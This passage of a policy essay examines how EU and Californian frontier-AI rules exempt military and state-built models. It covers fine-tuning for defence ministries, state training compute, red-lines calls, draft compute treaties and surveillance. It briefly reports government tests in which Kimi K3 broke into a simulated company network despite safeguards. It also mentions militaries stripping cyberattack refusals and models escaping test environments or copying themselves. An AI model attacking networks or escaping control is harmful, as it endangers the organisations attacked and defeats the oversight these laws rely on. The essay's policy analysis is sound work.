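| Adapted by its developer for a defence ministry | Duties continue for the original and, on the literal reading, for the adapted model; none for the military system | Duties for both versions, with concessions if the customer is the US government | Duties for the original; unclear for the adapted version |
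| Built in a state laboratory for military use, never sold | Probably none | Probably none | None if a presidential decree designates it; otherwise uncertain |

The European Commission treats any later development of a model by the same provider, or on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model's life. A company that retrains its public model on military data would therefore have to keep assessing it. Responsibility is less clear if the ministry does the retraining. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify somebody else's model become providers only in exceptional cases, so the ministry would probably have no duties for the changes it made.

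France is close to this situation. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral. Marchandon reported for Reuters that the ministry will run Mistral's models on French infrastructure and that Mistral will fine-tune them. The Code of Practice asks developers to consider the software that customers may foreseeably build a model into. A company may know little about that software if it runs on a classified network.

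California's concessions cover only the US federal government, so a Californian company could have more duties for a version of a model it made for the French army than for one it made for the Pentagon.

These laws don't cover a state laboratory, mainly because they regulate people who do business. In California, the laboratory would be outside the law even without the provisions on federal activity and contracts. In the EU, deleting the military exclusion would bring it under the law only if courts accepted Pistillo's argument about models in internal use. A legislature that wanted to cover such a laboratory would have to say so in the statute and have the duties start when the laboratory trains a model or uses it internally.

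### Whether states build frontier models

The public evidence suggests that states do build large models, but not at the frontier. A common estimate of the computing power behind a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Both fall below the EU's threshold, and both are public.

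The United States has more capacity. Its Energy Department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, and a November 2025 presidential order launched the Genesis Mission to train scientific models on federal data. But in 2025 Los Alamos, one of the department's nuclear weapons laboratories, turned to OpenAI for a reasoning model to run on its own supercomputer. In China, the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters in 2021, though companies now develop the leading Chinese models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, whose weights the American company Meta had published, for intelligence work.

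None of this rules out a secret programme. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their survey of AI rules because many of the relevant instruments are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule is missing or secret. They have some of the same difficulty telling whether a state has a secret model or none at all, although large data centres are hard to hide.

Cost is another obstacle. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost between $4 billion and $12 billion in two years. They also report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Most governments could not afford to keep up, but these two could, and other states would worry most about a secret programme in either.

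States may not need to build their own AI models while they can direct domestic AI companies. The US export order of June 2026, for example, covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. But disputes such as the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic give governments some reason to want a model that no supplier can restrict.

### The replies to the criticism

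The best reply to this concern is that companies build the leading models, and most of those companies already have duties under the AI Act or American state law. If a defence ministry buys one of these models, someone has at least assessed the original version for catastrophic risk. That assessment covers most of the danger for now, because a model gains most of its abilities in the main training run.

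Adaptation can still change the risk. A ministry may want a model that no longer refuses to help with cyberattacks, and may connect it to networks and secret data that the developer never tested it with. If a model's weights are published, any army with enough computers can adapt it without telling the developer. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, with plans to publish its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests in which Kimi K3 broke through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

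*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that commercial models give adversaries more ways to attack the weapons and intelligence systems that rely on them, and that militaries may need to insulate their AI from these models. This is sensible advice, but a defence ministry that followed it by training a separate model would be replacing a product that carries catastrophic-risk duties with one that probably has none.

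Defenders of the exemptions add that a partial rule is better than none. That is true unless the rule pushes risky work into exempt settings, and there is little sign of companies moving work for this reason. Space War reports that defence provides 10% to 15% of Mistral's revenue, so Mistral would lose most of its business if it served only defence customers to avoid the EU's duties. Companies would also gain little by avoiding the present laws, which mostly require developers to assess and report risks. A law that stopped training runs would create a stronger incentive to use the exemptions, especially for a government that wanted a model its companies were forbidden to build.

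The last reply is that states would reject anything more. Governments' conduct in the AI Act negotiations supports this where the supervisor is foreign or shared with other states, but they are more willing to regulate their own services. Constantino and van der Linden point out that the Dutch intelligence law of 2017 already requires accurate, complete data and trustworthy algorithmic models, which may come close to some of the AI Act's requirements. A national law could likewise require a military laboratory to test a frontier model for loss of control. This requirement would have to be explicit, because a duty to keep data accurate does not stop a model from escaping a test environment.

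### Red lines, draft treaties and calls to slow down

More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. The call has no exemption for armed forces. Its suggested examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without human control. Governments would be the main offenders on several of these. The call does not specify how anyone would check a secret laboratory, and by early December 2026 governments had not agreed on such limits.

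Draft treaties on advanced AI address that question by regulating computing power. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement to be led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and place large collections of AI chips under monitoring. Because the limit applies to the size of the training run, a ministry could not avoid it by keeping its model off the market. The limit would also have prohibited Falcon 180B and Apertus, although neither is known to have endangered anyone. The great powers seem unlikely to open their military data centres to one another. Arda more modestly suggests a European agreement on military AI modelled on the AI Act's risk categories.

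The 2026 calls to pace AI development are mainly about companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing for frontier laboratories, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The wait would apply to a state laboratory only if the law defined it as a frontier laboratory. Otherwise, the government could hold back every American developer except itself, and rival states would have reason to suspect that it was using the time to catch up.

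### How much this would help against surveillance

A catastrophic-risk law without the exemption would reduce some surveillance harms. An intelligence service that had to test and document a frontier model would be more likely to notice that the model invents facts about people, and better security would make it harder for thieves to steal the model and use it for spying. The EU's rules would help more than California's because they include large-scale harm to fundamental rights in systemic risk, while California's cover only deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

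Most surveillance would be unaffected, however. A face-matching program uses a tiny fraction of the computing power threshold in these laws, so an agency could go on scanning crowds without any new duty. A frontier model that passes every safety test may also be a better surveillance tool, because it reliably does what the agency wants. Conversely, a model that designs pathogens can be extremely dangerous without processing anyone's personal data, so data protection law does not protect against it.

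The two aims also call for different kinds of oversight. An inspector with a security clearance can check in secret whether a model might escape control, and the public need not learn the result. Someone an agency has wrongly identified needs to find out and have access to a court. Some precautions against catastrophe even require more surveillance. GGI lists vetting users and monitoring them for misuse among the measures suggested for models with systemic risk. A company that watches for attempts to build a biological weapon must also examine what its other customers type, and an intelligence service may ask to see the records.
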